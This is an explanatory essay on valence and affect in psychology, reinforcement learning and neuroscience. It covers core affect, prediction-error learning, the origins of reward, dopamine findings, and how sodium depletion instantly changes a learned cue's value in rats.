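# Valence and affect as learned, context-sensitive signals of what an agent values

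## What valence, affect, reward and value mean

A hot bath feels good to someone chilled from the snow and bad to someone already overheated, even if the water is the same temperature. Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, called this dependence of pleasure on the state of the body alliesthesia. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* (2014) gives fever as an example. The body regulates its core temperature around a set point, normally about 37°C. Warmth on the skin is unpleasant to a healthy person whose core has risen to 37.5°C. But if a fever has raised the set point to 38°C, a core at 37.5°C is too cold, and the same warmth is pleasant.

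Valence is psychologists' term for how good or bad a feeling is. One family of theories treats it as the signal by which an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, works out what it values. According to these theories, people and animals learn valence from experience. Someone who was sick all night after eating chicken salad, for example, may find chicken disgusting for weeks. They also hold that valence depends on context, which includes the state of the body, what else might have happened, and what the person believes is going on. Jumping from an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper trusts the parachute.

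Some of these parts can be present without the others. Pain is bad without any learning, as is a strange object looming suddenly overhead, so learning can account for much of valence but not all of it. An animal could learn to like a food and still like it just as much when full, which would be learning without sensitivity to context. A signal could also be learned and sensitive to context but track something other than what the agent values, such as how surprising the last few minutes have been. The claim about computing value is the boldest of the three, and its meaning depends heavily on which sense of "value" a theorist uses.

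### Affect, valence and arousal

Affect is feeling in general, from a faint liking for a tune to rage, grief or a low mood that lasts for weeks. The word also has a narrower technical use that owes much to the psychologist James Russell, whose *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003) defined core affect as a bodily and neural state that a person can notice as a simple feeling, and that blends two dimensions. Valence runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy. Arousal, the sense of energy or mobilisation, runs from sleep through drowsiness and alertness to frenzy. A person's core affect at any moment is a single point defined by these two dimensions. Elation is pleasant with high arousal, serenity is pleasant with low arousal, anxiety is unpleasant with high arousal, and lethargy is unpleasant with low arousal.

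Russell compares core affect with felt temperature. People can notice that they are warm without having a word for it or any idea why, and core affect likewise need not be about anything. Russell describes the pleasure dimension as an assessment of one's current condition. That sounds like a valuation, but of how one is doing rather than of any particular thing.

Core affect leads to liking or disliking something only when a person attributes the feeling to it. People cannot observe what causes their core affect, so they infer a cause, usually quickly and automatically, and sometimes wrongly. Someone who is cheerful because of the weather may attribute the cheerfulness to a new acquaintance and overrate that person's charm. A feeling can therefore accurately reflect a person's own state but be a poor guide to the object they attribute it to, which can make it hard to infer values from feelings.

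Valence is distinct from sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may enjoy a normally pleasant taste less, or not at all, while its quality and intensity stay much the same. Valence is also distinct from the judgment that something is pleasant. Russell gives the example of a depressed patient who agrees that the sunset is beautiful but feels no better for seeing it.

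Emotions and moods are both kinds of affect. An emotion is usually brief and is about something, such as a bear on the path. A mood lasts longer, is more diffuse, and need not be about anything; Russell defines it as prolonged core affect with no object, or only a vague one. In Russell's account a full emotional episode has many ingredients. Alice, strolling through the woods, meets a bear. Her core affect lurches from tranquillity to distress, she attributes the change to the bear, she appraises the danger, her body readies itself, she runs, and at some point she may notice that she is afraid. (An appraisal is an evaluation, often automatic, of what an event means for the one who faces it.)

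The same Alice had earlier seen the film *Aliens*. She was frightened, enjoyed it, and would pay to see it again. English uses one word, "fear", for this experience and the one she would run from, so the name of an emotion does not determine its valence. Valence and arousal together are also not enough to identify an emotion. Russell concedes that an earlier model built on only those two dimensions could not adequately explain how fear, anger, jealousy and shame differ.

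Researchers still disagree about whether valence is a single scale running from unpleasant to pleasant. Many treat it as one, while others, as *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (2019) notes, treat pleasant and unpleasant as distinct, separable processes. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers takes a middle position. He argues that good and bad feelings share a scale of magnitude, since people can weigh one against the other, but don't lie on a single line with zero in the middle, since largely different brain networks handle them.

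A second disagreement concerns consciousness. Russell defines core affect as consciously accessible, but Carruthers holds that valence can operate before anything reaches awareness. His example is a proof-reader who reads the word "island" and is suddenly daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. On this account, the word unconsciously activated a memory of the holiday, and the memory's positive valence drew the proof-reader's attention to it. If that is right, asking people how they feel will miss some of the valence that influences them.

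Researchers are unlikely to agree on a standard vocabulary soon. Schiller, Yu, Alia-Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to build a common framework in *The Human Affectome*, a paper with 176 authors. They began by observing that theories in the field had been multiplying without merging.

### Reward, value function and prediction error

The terms "reward" and "value" come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error what to do. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, a positive or negative number that marks the outcome as good or bad for the purposes of learning. A value function is a learned estimate of the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward. Reward and value often differ. An hour in the dentist's chair brings negative reward, but the state can have a high value because it leads to months without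 toothache. Without rewards there would be no value to estimate, but an agent that wants the most reward over time should choose by value, because value takes later consequences into account.

The agent has to learn those values, and it learns from prediction errors, the differences between what happened and what it expected. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the standard formula:

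δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

In words, the error equals the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The symbols are these:

- δ(t), delta, is the prediction error at time t.
- r(t) is the reward received at that time.
- V(t) is the agent's present estimate of all the reward to come, counting from time t.
- V(t + 1) is the same kind of estimate made one step later, from the state in which the agent then finds itself.
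- γ, gamma, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

The formula works because all the reward from now on equals the reward now plus the discounted reward from the next step on. If the agent's estimates were right, V(t) would equal r(t) + γV(t + 1) on average, so a consistent gap between the two means the estimates need correcting. The agent can measure this gap after a single step, without waiting to see how everything turns out. It then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to the old estimate.

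Suppose an agent values its present state at 5, receives a reward of 2, and arrives in a state that it values at 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 2 + 3.6 − 5 = 0.6, which means things went slightly better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.06. If the agent had started with an estimate of 5.6, the same reward would have produced no error and the estimate would not have changed. If the estimate had been 5 but the reward had not arrived, the error would have been −1.4, even though nothing bad happened besides the missing reward.

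A good feeling might depend on the reward just received, the value of the state, or how much better events are than expected. A large pay rise feels better than a small one, which suggests that feeling depends on reward. But an employee who expected a promotion may be miserable at keeping the same job, while a colleague who expected dismissal is elated to keep theirs, which suggests that it depends on prediction error. These examples come from *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), in which people chose between pictures that paid out money and rated how they felt. Reward, prediction error and comparison with the option not taken each contributed to the ratings, so valence does not correspond to just one term in the formula.

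Authors define "reward" differently. For Parr and colleagues, it is a desirable external stimulus, such as money or tasty food. For Schultz and colleagues, it is the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state, and it varies with the creature's condition and experience. In the mathematics, reward is a signal, r(t), available to the learner. In a brain, r(t) probably summarises the combined effect of many systems rather than representing a single signal.

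The definition of reward affects how one interprets results. Parr and colleagues found that participants preferred options that had led to better feelings, beyond any preference for options that had paid more, and concluded that affect reinforces choice alongside reward. A theorist who counts any internal signal that trains choice as reward could accept the same data but conclude that affect is part of the reward.

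### Four senses of "value"

"Value" can mean four different things when a man who is trying to stop drinking orders a whisky after work. It can mean the reward from a single outcome, such as the warmth and ease he feels while drinking. It can also mean expected future reward, which includes the bad night and the quarrel the next morning. To an economist, value is the worth shown by choice. If he would pay up to twelve pounds for the glass, or gives up his supper for it, that ranks the drink against money and food without any assumption about pleasure. Finally, value can mean what he holds dear. He may care most about staying sober and being someone his daughter can rely on, and would sincerely say so with the glass in his hand.

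The gap between the pleasure of the drink and its expected future reward depends partly on the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If the drink is worth 10 this evening and the consequences are worth −30 one step later, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a total of 10 − 27, or −17, and drinking is a mistake. A discount factor of 0.2 gives 10 − 6, or 4, and drinking is the better option. The formula doesn't fix the discount factor, so someone has to choose one before expected future reward is a single number.

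The gap between all this and what the man holds dear is of a different kind. His sobriety enters the calculation only if something in him turns it into reward, perhaps pride at refusing or shame at giving in. Theories that ground a person's values in affect require some such route. It may well exist, but showing that it does takes a separate argument. Even good evidence that valence tracks expected reward doesn't establish that it tracks considered values, meaning what a person would stand by on reflection. Much of the appeal of the claim that valence computes what an agent values comes from conflating these two senses of "values".

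Carruthers also uses a biological sense of value, adaptive value, which concerns what helped ancestral organisms survive and reproduce. This sense belongs to a theory of what valence represents, and it need not match any of the man's four.

### Two uses of "valence"

For Carruthers, valence is the pleasant or unpleasant component that all affective states share, from pain and thirst to grief, desire and cheerfulness. It lets a person compare imagined options by how good or bad each one feels, supplies the errors from which evaluations are learned, and draws attention to what matters. Carruthers separates valence from the urge to act. For example, appraising a bear as dangerous triggers both an impulse to run and a bad feeling, and neither has to cause the other.

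Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, uses "valence" for something closer to motivation. In Byrnes (2023), *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, valence is a control signal that acts on thoughts. If a person thinks of opening the window and the signal is positive, the thought persists and may lead them to get up and open it. If the signal is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this with a bacterium that keeps swimming while things go well and tumbles into a new direction when they don't. He guesses that the human signal descends from a similar mechanism in worm-like ancestors about 600 million years ago.

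In reinforcement learning terms, Byrnes's signal is part reward function and part value function. Innate drives, such as avoiding pain or eating when hungry, can set it directly, as a reward would. It also depends on what is expected to follow, as a value function does, so the idea of walking to the shop for sweets can be positive even if the walk is no fun. The signal attaches to a thought rather than an activity, so going to the gym may be appealing when thought of as "keeping my New Year's resolution" and unappealing when thought of as "that loud, cold, smelly room".

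The two uses of "valence" differ in ordinary cases. Someone who is cold climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater. The climb is mildly unpleasant, but for Byrnes the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence because it moves the person to go. Someone working on an equation considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it will not help, and moves on. For Byrnes that thought had negative valence, though it need not have felt bad.

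Byrnes and Carruthers use "valence" differently, and the difference matters most when asking whether valence drives choice. In Byrnes's usage, people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence. Byrnes says this should sound almost like a tautology, but whether the brain contains a signal with those properties remains an open question. In Carruthers's usage, whether pleasantness guides choice is an empirical question, and evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately bears on the answer. Byrnes says the literature uses "valence" for dozens of different things, so two authors who both write that valence guides behaviour may be making different claims.

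## How things acquire valence through learning

The prediction-error formula takes reward as given, so an agent needs a source of r(t) before it can learn. Animals find some events good or bad from birth, and the usual explanation is that natural selection favored those that found injury unpleasant and food pleasant, because they left more descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that explanation into a definition precise enough to simulate.

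### Where reward comes from

The definition starts with a learning agent that will live in an environment picked at random from some range. Its life leaves a history, h, of everything it met and did. A fitness function, F, gives that history a score that stands in for reproductive success. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one that produces the highest average fitness in agents that learn from it:

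r* = arg max E[F(h)]

E[F(h)] is the agent's expected fitness, averaged over environments and luck, and "arg max" picks the reward function that maximizes it. The agent never observes F and learns only from r. Real organisms are in the same position because, as Sotala (2016) points out in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, they cannot observe how an action affects their lifetime fitness, so they cannot pursue fitness directly.

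In the simulations, the best reward function differed from one that simply rewards the agent for whatever raises its fitness. One agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box held food, but the agent could eat only in the single time step when the box was half open, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, which mimicked childhood, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness.

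Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave an agent 0.5 for being full with both boxes open and 0.3 for being full with one open. It gave −0.05 for each step the agent was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half open. This smaller penalty made it worth opening even an empty box. The agent played with the boxes and learned where they were before food appeared after step 10,000, so it ate at nearly its full adult rate as soon as there was food. An agent with the best reward function based on eating alone still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food, and it ate less over its lifetime. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

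In a second simulation, drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. The positions of the food and water changed from one life to the next, so the reward function could not include them. It could only reflect that water matters in every environment, and each agent had to learn where the water was. This suggests that valence, too, combines innate reward for what stays constant across lives with learned value for what is particular to one life.

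Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that play and exploration are innately rewarding. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned reward loses its force unless it is often paired with the innate reward it predicts, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal without such pairing.

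In these simulations, the researchers chose the fitness score and used an exhaustive search in place of evolution. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation with no central fitness evaluation, in which agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and births and deaths depend on the agents' age and energy. We can't learn from either kind of simulation what evolution made rewarding for humans, but both show that an innate reward can be useful even if it doesn't resemble fitness at all.

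### From the assault back to the street

Sotala gives the example of someone who has been assaulted on a particular street and may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again. The street itself wasn't what hurt them, so the bad feeling must come from the assault. Prediction errors can transfer that feeling from the assault back to the street where it happened.

We can treat the walk as a chain of three states: the street, the corner and the assault. The assault has a reward of −10, and the other two have a reward of 0. All the values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing follows the assault. The walker updates the value of each state when leaving it.

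| After walk | Street | Corner | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −2.53 | −6.19 | −9.38 |
| Very many | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

On the first walk, only the assault produces an error, of −10, and half of that is added to the assault's value, which falls to −5. On the second walk, the corner leads to a state now worth −5, so the error at the corner is 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, and the corner's value falls to −2.25. On the third walk, the corner's negative value lowers the street's value too, although nothing bad has ever happened at either place.

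A person can learn to fear a street after one assault, but this version of the algorithm would take three, because it moves bad value back only one state per walk. Raising the learning rate would not fix this. A common remedy is to add a fading trace of recently visited states, so that one event changes the values of several of them at once. If the trace halves at each step, the corner's value changes half as much as the assault's, and the street's a quarter as much. Going over the event afterwards might also work, if people can learn from trains of thought as they do from events.

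The same formula describes unlearning. Suppose the values have settled and the walker passes the corner safely. The corner now leads to nothing bad, so the error is 0 − (−9) = +9, and the corner's value rises from −9 to −4.5. But a person who avoids the street never has that experience, so the fear doesn't change.

Sotala compares this with a pattern described in the therapy literature. A person who is afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo. They may then become anxious about any situation in which somebody might invite them to a zoo, and later about situations that could lead to those. Every walk in the street example ended in real harm, but this person may not have met a snake in years. The formula can still account for this, because a state that already has a bad value lowers the value of the states before it, just as a bad reward would. It also implies that the fear should weaken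 with each step away from the snake, because the discount factor shrinks it. Sotala presents the comparison as a resemblance and gives no measurements of how the fear spreads.

### Learned guesses and innate overrides

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, which he thinks of as circuits that the genome builds to give certain signals in certain situations. He distinguishes drives from goals such as getting out of debt, which a person assembles from concepts learned during life.

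In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes distinguishes the "actual valence", which is the control signal in his theory, from the "valence guess", a learned estimate of what that signal is about to be. Much of the time the brain uses the guess as the actual valence, but an innate drive can override the guess.

Suppose someone expects to dislike an unfamiliar stew and guesses its valence will be −2. They are hungry and the stew is good, so the drive to eat when hungry sets the actual valence to +5. The guess was too low by 7, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it rises to −1.3. When no drive overrides a guess, the actual valence is the guess itself (here, −2), so the error is zero and the guess doesn't change.

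In the formula for the street, a corner where nothing happens counts as a reward of 0, so the corner's bad value shrinks with every safe walk. In Byrnes's account, a drive that gives no signal doesn't count as a zero. Learned likes and dislikes can still fade because a guess also moves towards the valence of whatever usually comes next. Without this second rule they would be permanent, which contradicts the evidence that learned rewards fade. A bell that keeps leading to an empty bowl will lose its appeal as long as the empty bowl has little appeal of its own. A dislike should last longest when the thoughts that usually follow it are unpleasant too.

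Byrnes proposes that the valence guess for a whole thought is roughly a weighted sum of the guesses for its parts. The guess for a thought about a teddy bear on the bed, for example, combines the valences of that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. An obvious counterexample is that people enjoy the thought of their enemies losing, even though "enemy" has negative valence. Byrnes says innate social drives override the sum here. This makes the theory harder to test, because a drive could explain any feeling that doesn't match the sum. A test would need an independent account of when each drive acts. Byrnes accepts that the theory requires studying how the drives work, and says he may not have sorted out all the details.

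### Valence passing between thoughts and concepts

On Byrnes's account, valence can change through thought alone. If thought X often brings on thought Y, the guess for X moves towards the valence of Y, even if nothing happens in the outside world. For the person who sees the gym as both a New Year's resolution and a loud, cold room, the resolution might be worth +4 and the noise −2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, thinking of the resolution and then of the noise lowers the resolution to 3.4. Going from the noise back to the resolution raises the noise to −1.46. After enough repetitions, the resolution is less inspiring and the noise less off-putting.

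Through the same process, someone who keeps going over an assault could pass bad valence back to the corner and the street without a second attack. The process would also attach valence to concepts too broad to be good or bad as a whole. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, but the word "capitalism" feels strongly negative to the friend and positive to Byrnes. They reconcile these feelings with their agreement on policy mostly by disagreeing about what counts as capitalism. Byrnes sees the valence of such a concept as a learned rule of thumb, so the more a plan resembles capitalism, the better or worse it seems at first glance.

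Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, gives transfer between concepts a mathematical form. Innate valence comes from the senses, for example from a sweet taste. It flows into whichever concepts are active at the time or were active just before, and it stays there as learned valence. Learned valence then spreads between connected concepts that are active together, rather as heat spreads from a warm object to a cool one. If concept i has valence Uᵢ and is connected to one other active concept, j, its change in one step is:

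β(Uⱼ − Uᵢ) − sign(Uᵢ) · η · |Uⱼ − Uᵢ|

β is the rate of flow and η is the rate of loss. The sign term is +1 for a positive valence and −1 for a negative one, so the loss pulls a concept's valence towards zero. Suppose food stands at 10 and home at 2, with β at 0.2 and η at 0.05. Home gains 1.6 and loses 0.4, which takes it to 3.2. Food gives up 1.6 and loses another 0.4, which takes it to 8. The total has fallen from 12 to 11.2.

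In Wang's model, unlike in prediction-error learning, a concept that passes valence to another loses some of its own. Food loses some of its valence to home, whereas the corner made the street worse without becoming any less bad itself. If Wang is right, playing a favourite song on a dull commute should make the commute more pleasant and the song less so. The losses also produce extinction, the fading of a learned response, because a concept loses some of its valence each time it is active without its innate source, until none is left.

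Wang ran a toy simulation with four concepts: food, home, an intruder and pain. Home was first active alongside food, then alongside the intruder and pain, then alongside food again. A large enough loss of positive valence triggered an anger mechanism, which slowed the losses and restored some of the positive valence home had lost. The mechanism also delayed recovery, because the anger remaining in the third phase blocked the valence that food would otherwise have supplied. Wang describes the model's premises as an educated guess. The simulation shows how the equations behave, and Wang did not fit them to data from people or animals.

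### Conditioning in people and in a neural network

Evidence that people acquire valence by association comes mostly from conditioning experiments. The experimenter repeatedly pairs a neutral image, such as a patch of slanted stripes, with something already emotional, such as an electric shock or a reward. *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Leem, Keil and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary of this research that the neutral image comes to evoke responses like those to the shock or reward. People also respond to images that resemble the one they were trained on. Researchers measure these responses with ratings, skin conductance and heart rate. Ratings matter most for valence, because skin conductance shows that a person is aroused but not whether the feeling is good or bad.

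Leem and colleagues built a neural network that learns in a similar way. They started with a network already trained to recognise objects in images, and trained added layers to predict how pleasant people would find a picture, from 1 (extremely unpleasant) to 9 (extremely pleasant). Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.4. The researchers then had it predict the ratings of 22 very unpleasant photographs, each shown beside stripes at 45 degrees, and 22 very pleasant ones, each shown beside stripes at 135 degrees.

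Before this training, the network rated both sets of stripes close to neutral, at 5.37 and 5.48. Afterwards, with no photograph present, it rated the 45-degree stripes 2.31 and the 135-degree stripes 8.01. The effect generalised to stripes at angles not used in training, though it shrank as the angle moved away from the trained one. It also generalised, more weakly, to stripes in a different part of the image. When the researchers shuffled the ratings of the photographs, the network formed no association.

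The results resemble human conditioning, but the training was fundamentally different. The network received the correct rating on every trial and saw the stripes and the photograph together, so it did not have to pass value back from a later event to an earlier one. Its representation of the stripes also changed a great deal. A person who comes to fear a street can still recognise it, but a classifier that could read the angle of the stripes perfectly from the network's activity before conditioning did no better than chance afterwards. Leem and colleagues conclude that emotional information overwrote the angle, though the network might instead have stored the angle in a new form that the old classifier could not read.

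### What dopamine signals

The best-known evidence that brains compute prediction errors comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, to many regions at once. Schultz and colleagues reviewed recordings from these neurons in monkeys learning to reach for a lever when a light came on, to get fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived, which corresponds to a positive error in the formula. After several days, they fired at the light instead, much as bad value moved from the assault to the corner. They no longer responded to the juice, which corresponds to no error. If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, which corresponds to a negative error.

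Prediction errors also explain an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise and there is no error to learn from. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a test of whether dopamine causes this kind of learning. Steinberg and colleagues found that artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to make them learn about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked. Other experimenters found that briefly inhibiting the neurons mimicked a negative error.

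This evidence is less direct for the assault. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the bursts that Schultz and colleagues describe, and very few of the neurons responded to cues for unpleasant events. The same formula can describe learning about harm even if these neurons don't carry the error.

Dudhabhate and Costa say the basic finding is among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also list results that don't fit it. Many dopamine neurons show no such pattern. Dopamine can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a small change to the model can account for this. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, even though the error in value should be close to zero. The response to a reward also drops at once when the reward loses its value to the animal, without the gradual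 relearning that the simple formula requires. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either improve the framework substantially or abandon it.

Researchers disagree about whether dopamine prediction errors concern value at all. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine while animals learned which neutral cues went together, without any reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues, at sites that later showed the classic reward prediction errors. The researchers could distinguish this from a response to novelty or to how striking a cue was. If dopamine responds to surprises about neutral cues as well as rewards, a burst of it does not by itself show that something has gone well.

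Researchers also dispute how much an animal learns from each experience. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a brief tone came before sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in anticipation. With ten minutes between trials, they needed only 8.8. Total training time was the same, so removing nine out of every ten trials did not slow learning. Mice given one-minute gaps but only six trials a day did not learn faster, which rules out fewer daily trials as the reason for the difference. Learning per trial rose in proportion to the gap from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not up to an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Learning about electric shocks followed a similar rule.

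Ordinary prediction-error models leave the learning rate as a free parameter, which the worked example set at 0.5. Burke and colleagues conclude that the rate depends on how rarely the outcome occurs. Adding this rule to a standard model made it fit the mice's behaviour better, but still not as well as their own model did. If the rule extends to people and to rare events, it would help to explain why people can learn so much from a single assault.

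In their own model, the animal learns by looking back from each reward. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its memory of the share of rewards that come after the cue. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out the share of cues that are followed by a reward. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and receives 10 rewards, each after a tone. The tone came before 100% of the rewards. Multiplying that by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10 to 100, gives a 10% chance of a reward after the next tone.

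*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested an odd prediction this model makes about forgetting. The model predicts that when rewards stop, an animal stops expecting them after the tone, but it can't revise its memory of what came before rewards until it gets rewards without the tone. In the experiment, mice learned that either of two tones could bring sugar water. One group then heard only the first tone, without rewards, until they stopped licking. When the rewards came back, they relearned within a few trials. Another group also stopped getting rewards after the first tone but still got them after the second. These mice relearned the first tone as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, the memory survived.

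A rival explanation is that mice treat the unrewarded period as a separate situation, which protects the old memory. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave other mice the rewards only after they had stopped responding to the first tone, more than two days later. If the rival explanation were right, the old memory should have been protected by then, but the later rewards still erased it. The results favour the backward-looking model, though both papers come from the research group that proposed it. The experiments also measured licking and dopamine, which show what a mouse expects more directly than what it feels.

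The simple prediction-error account implies that enough safe walks would bring the street's value back to zero. On the backward-looking account, safe walks would calm the fear but leave the memory of what came before the assault, so the fear could return if assaults resumed. Only an assault somewhere else would weaken that memory. The experiments used tones and sugar water, so applying their results to an assault is a guess.

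## How bodily need changes value

Prediction errors change a value only after something has happened to the animal. A change in the body can alter a value sooner. Someone who has just finished a large meal doesn't have to start a second one to learn that it has lost its appeal. Cabanac's alliesthesia concerned the pleasure of a stimulus itself, such as a warm bath. In the 1980s the psychologist Frederick Toates extended the idea to learned cues. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he proposed that a cue for food attracts a hungry animal strongly and a full one much less. This leaves open how an animal could arrive at the right value in a bodily state it has never been in.

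### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used salt to test how bodily need changes value, because laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their feed and almost never run short of it. They trained 12 female rats in a chamber with retractable metal levers. One lever slid out of the wall with a sound and stayed out for eight seconds. As it went back in, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Nothing the rats did to the levers affected the squirts.

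The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected them with a diuretic, furosemide, and a hormone, deoxycorticosterone. Together these mimic the signals that reach the brain when the body lacks sodium. The next day the rats had an intense appetite for salt, probably for the first time in their lives. The experimenters showed them the levers again, this time without any squirts.

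When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Near the end of the salt lever's appearance, over 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, though none had yet tasted the strong solution in this state.

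Later that day the squirts resumed, and the rats found the salt pleasant. They showed 40 times as many signs of enjoyment as on any training day, and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Once the rats had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first one, because the rats had free access to a milder salt solution in the days between and could have learned from it.

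Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats to look for the brain regions involved. They measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in four conditions. Rats that met the salt lever while short of sodium had 1,700% more Fos than rats in a normal state in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, and over 450% more in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. The percentages are rough because there were so few rats in each condition. The paper also counts a rise in the orbitofrontal cortex among its findings, but that rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

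In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) had already run a similar experiment with tones instead of levers. They recorded from single neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. During training, these neurons fired strongly at the tone for sugar but not at the tone for salt. On the first test after sodium depletion, before the rats had tasted any salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone. Their response to a meaningless tone did not rise. Because rats can't approach and nibble a tone as they can a lever, the firing was unlikely to be a by-product of approach.

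These neurons also seem to affect behavior. In *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking* (2017), Chang, Smedley and colleagues used light to inhibit the neurons in sodium-depleted rats, which then became worse at seeking salt where they had learned to expect it. Sodium depletion also changes the response to the taste itself. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats' dopamine neurons fired below their usual rate when the animals tasted salt in a normal state. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than the researchers had previously seen with sugar.

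### What a single stored number leaves out

Suppose training has given the salt lever a value of −1.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the lever first appears without a squirt, the error is 0 − (−1.3), or 1.3, and the value rises to −1.17. Further appearances without a squirt would bring the value closer to zero but never above it. If the rat instead tasted the salt each time, and the taste was now worth +1.3, the lever's value would become positive only after the seventh tasting. The rats approached the lever before experiencing either kind of error.

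The rats had never encountered the lever while short of sodium. Even if a simple learner treated that situation as a new state with its own value, it could at best estimate that value from the nearest state it knew, in which the lever was associated with disgust.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) use the standard distinction in reinforcement learning between model-free and model-based learners. A model-free learner stores only how good or bad things have turned out, while a model-based learner also stores what leads to what and can work out a value when it needs one. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have learned that the lever meant an intensely salty taste, and stored this separately from how nasty the taste was. Otherwise, a need for salt could not have changed the value of that lever but not of the other two.

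Other experiments support the idea that animals learn which outcome a cue predicts as well as how valuable that outcome is. A familiar cue normally blocks learning about a cue added to it, but this blocking weakens if the experimenter switches to a different food of equal value. The switch would make no difference to an animal that had learned only the food's value. Animals can also come to dislike a food they haven't eaten recently if a cue for that food is later followed by illness.

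Still, every memory the rats had of intense salt was unpleasant, so knowing that salt was coming would not have been enough for them to expect it to be good now.

### Thirsty rats and sugar water

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often fail to adjust their choices when they go from being hungry to being thirsty. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and chain, so that the rats could learn nothing new from using them. Sugar water is the better choice for a thirsty animal, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

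Other rats had first spent some sessions in which they occasionally received food pellets and sugar water, with no lever or chain present. Those that had been thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, while those that had been hungry showed no preference. Dickinson and Balleine call the thirsty group's learning "incentive learning", in which an animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

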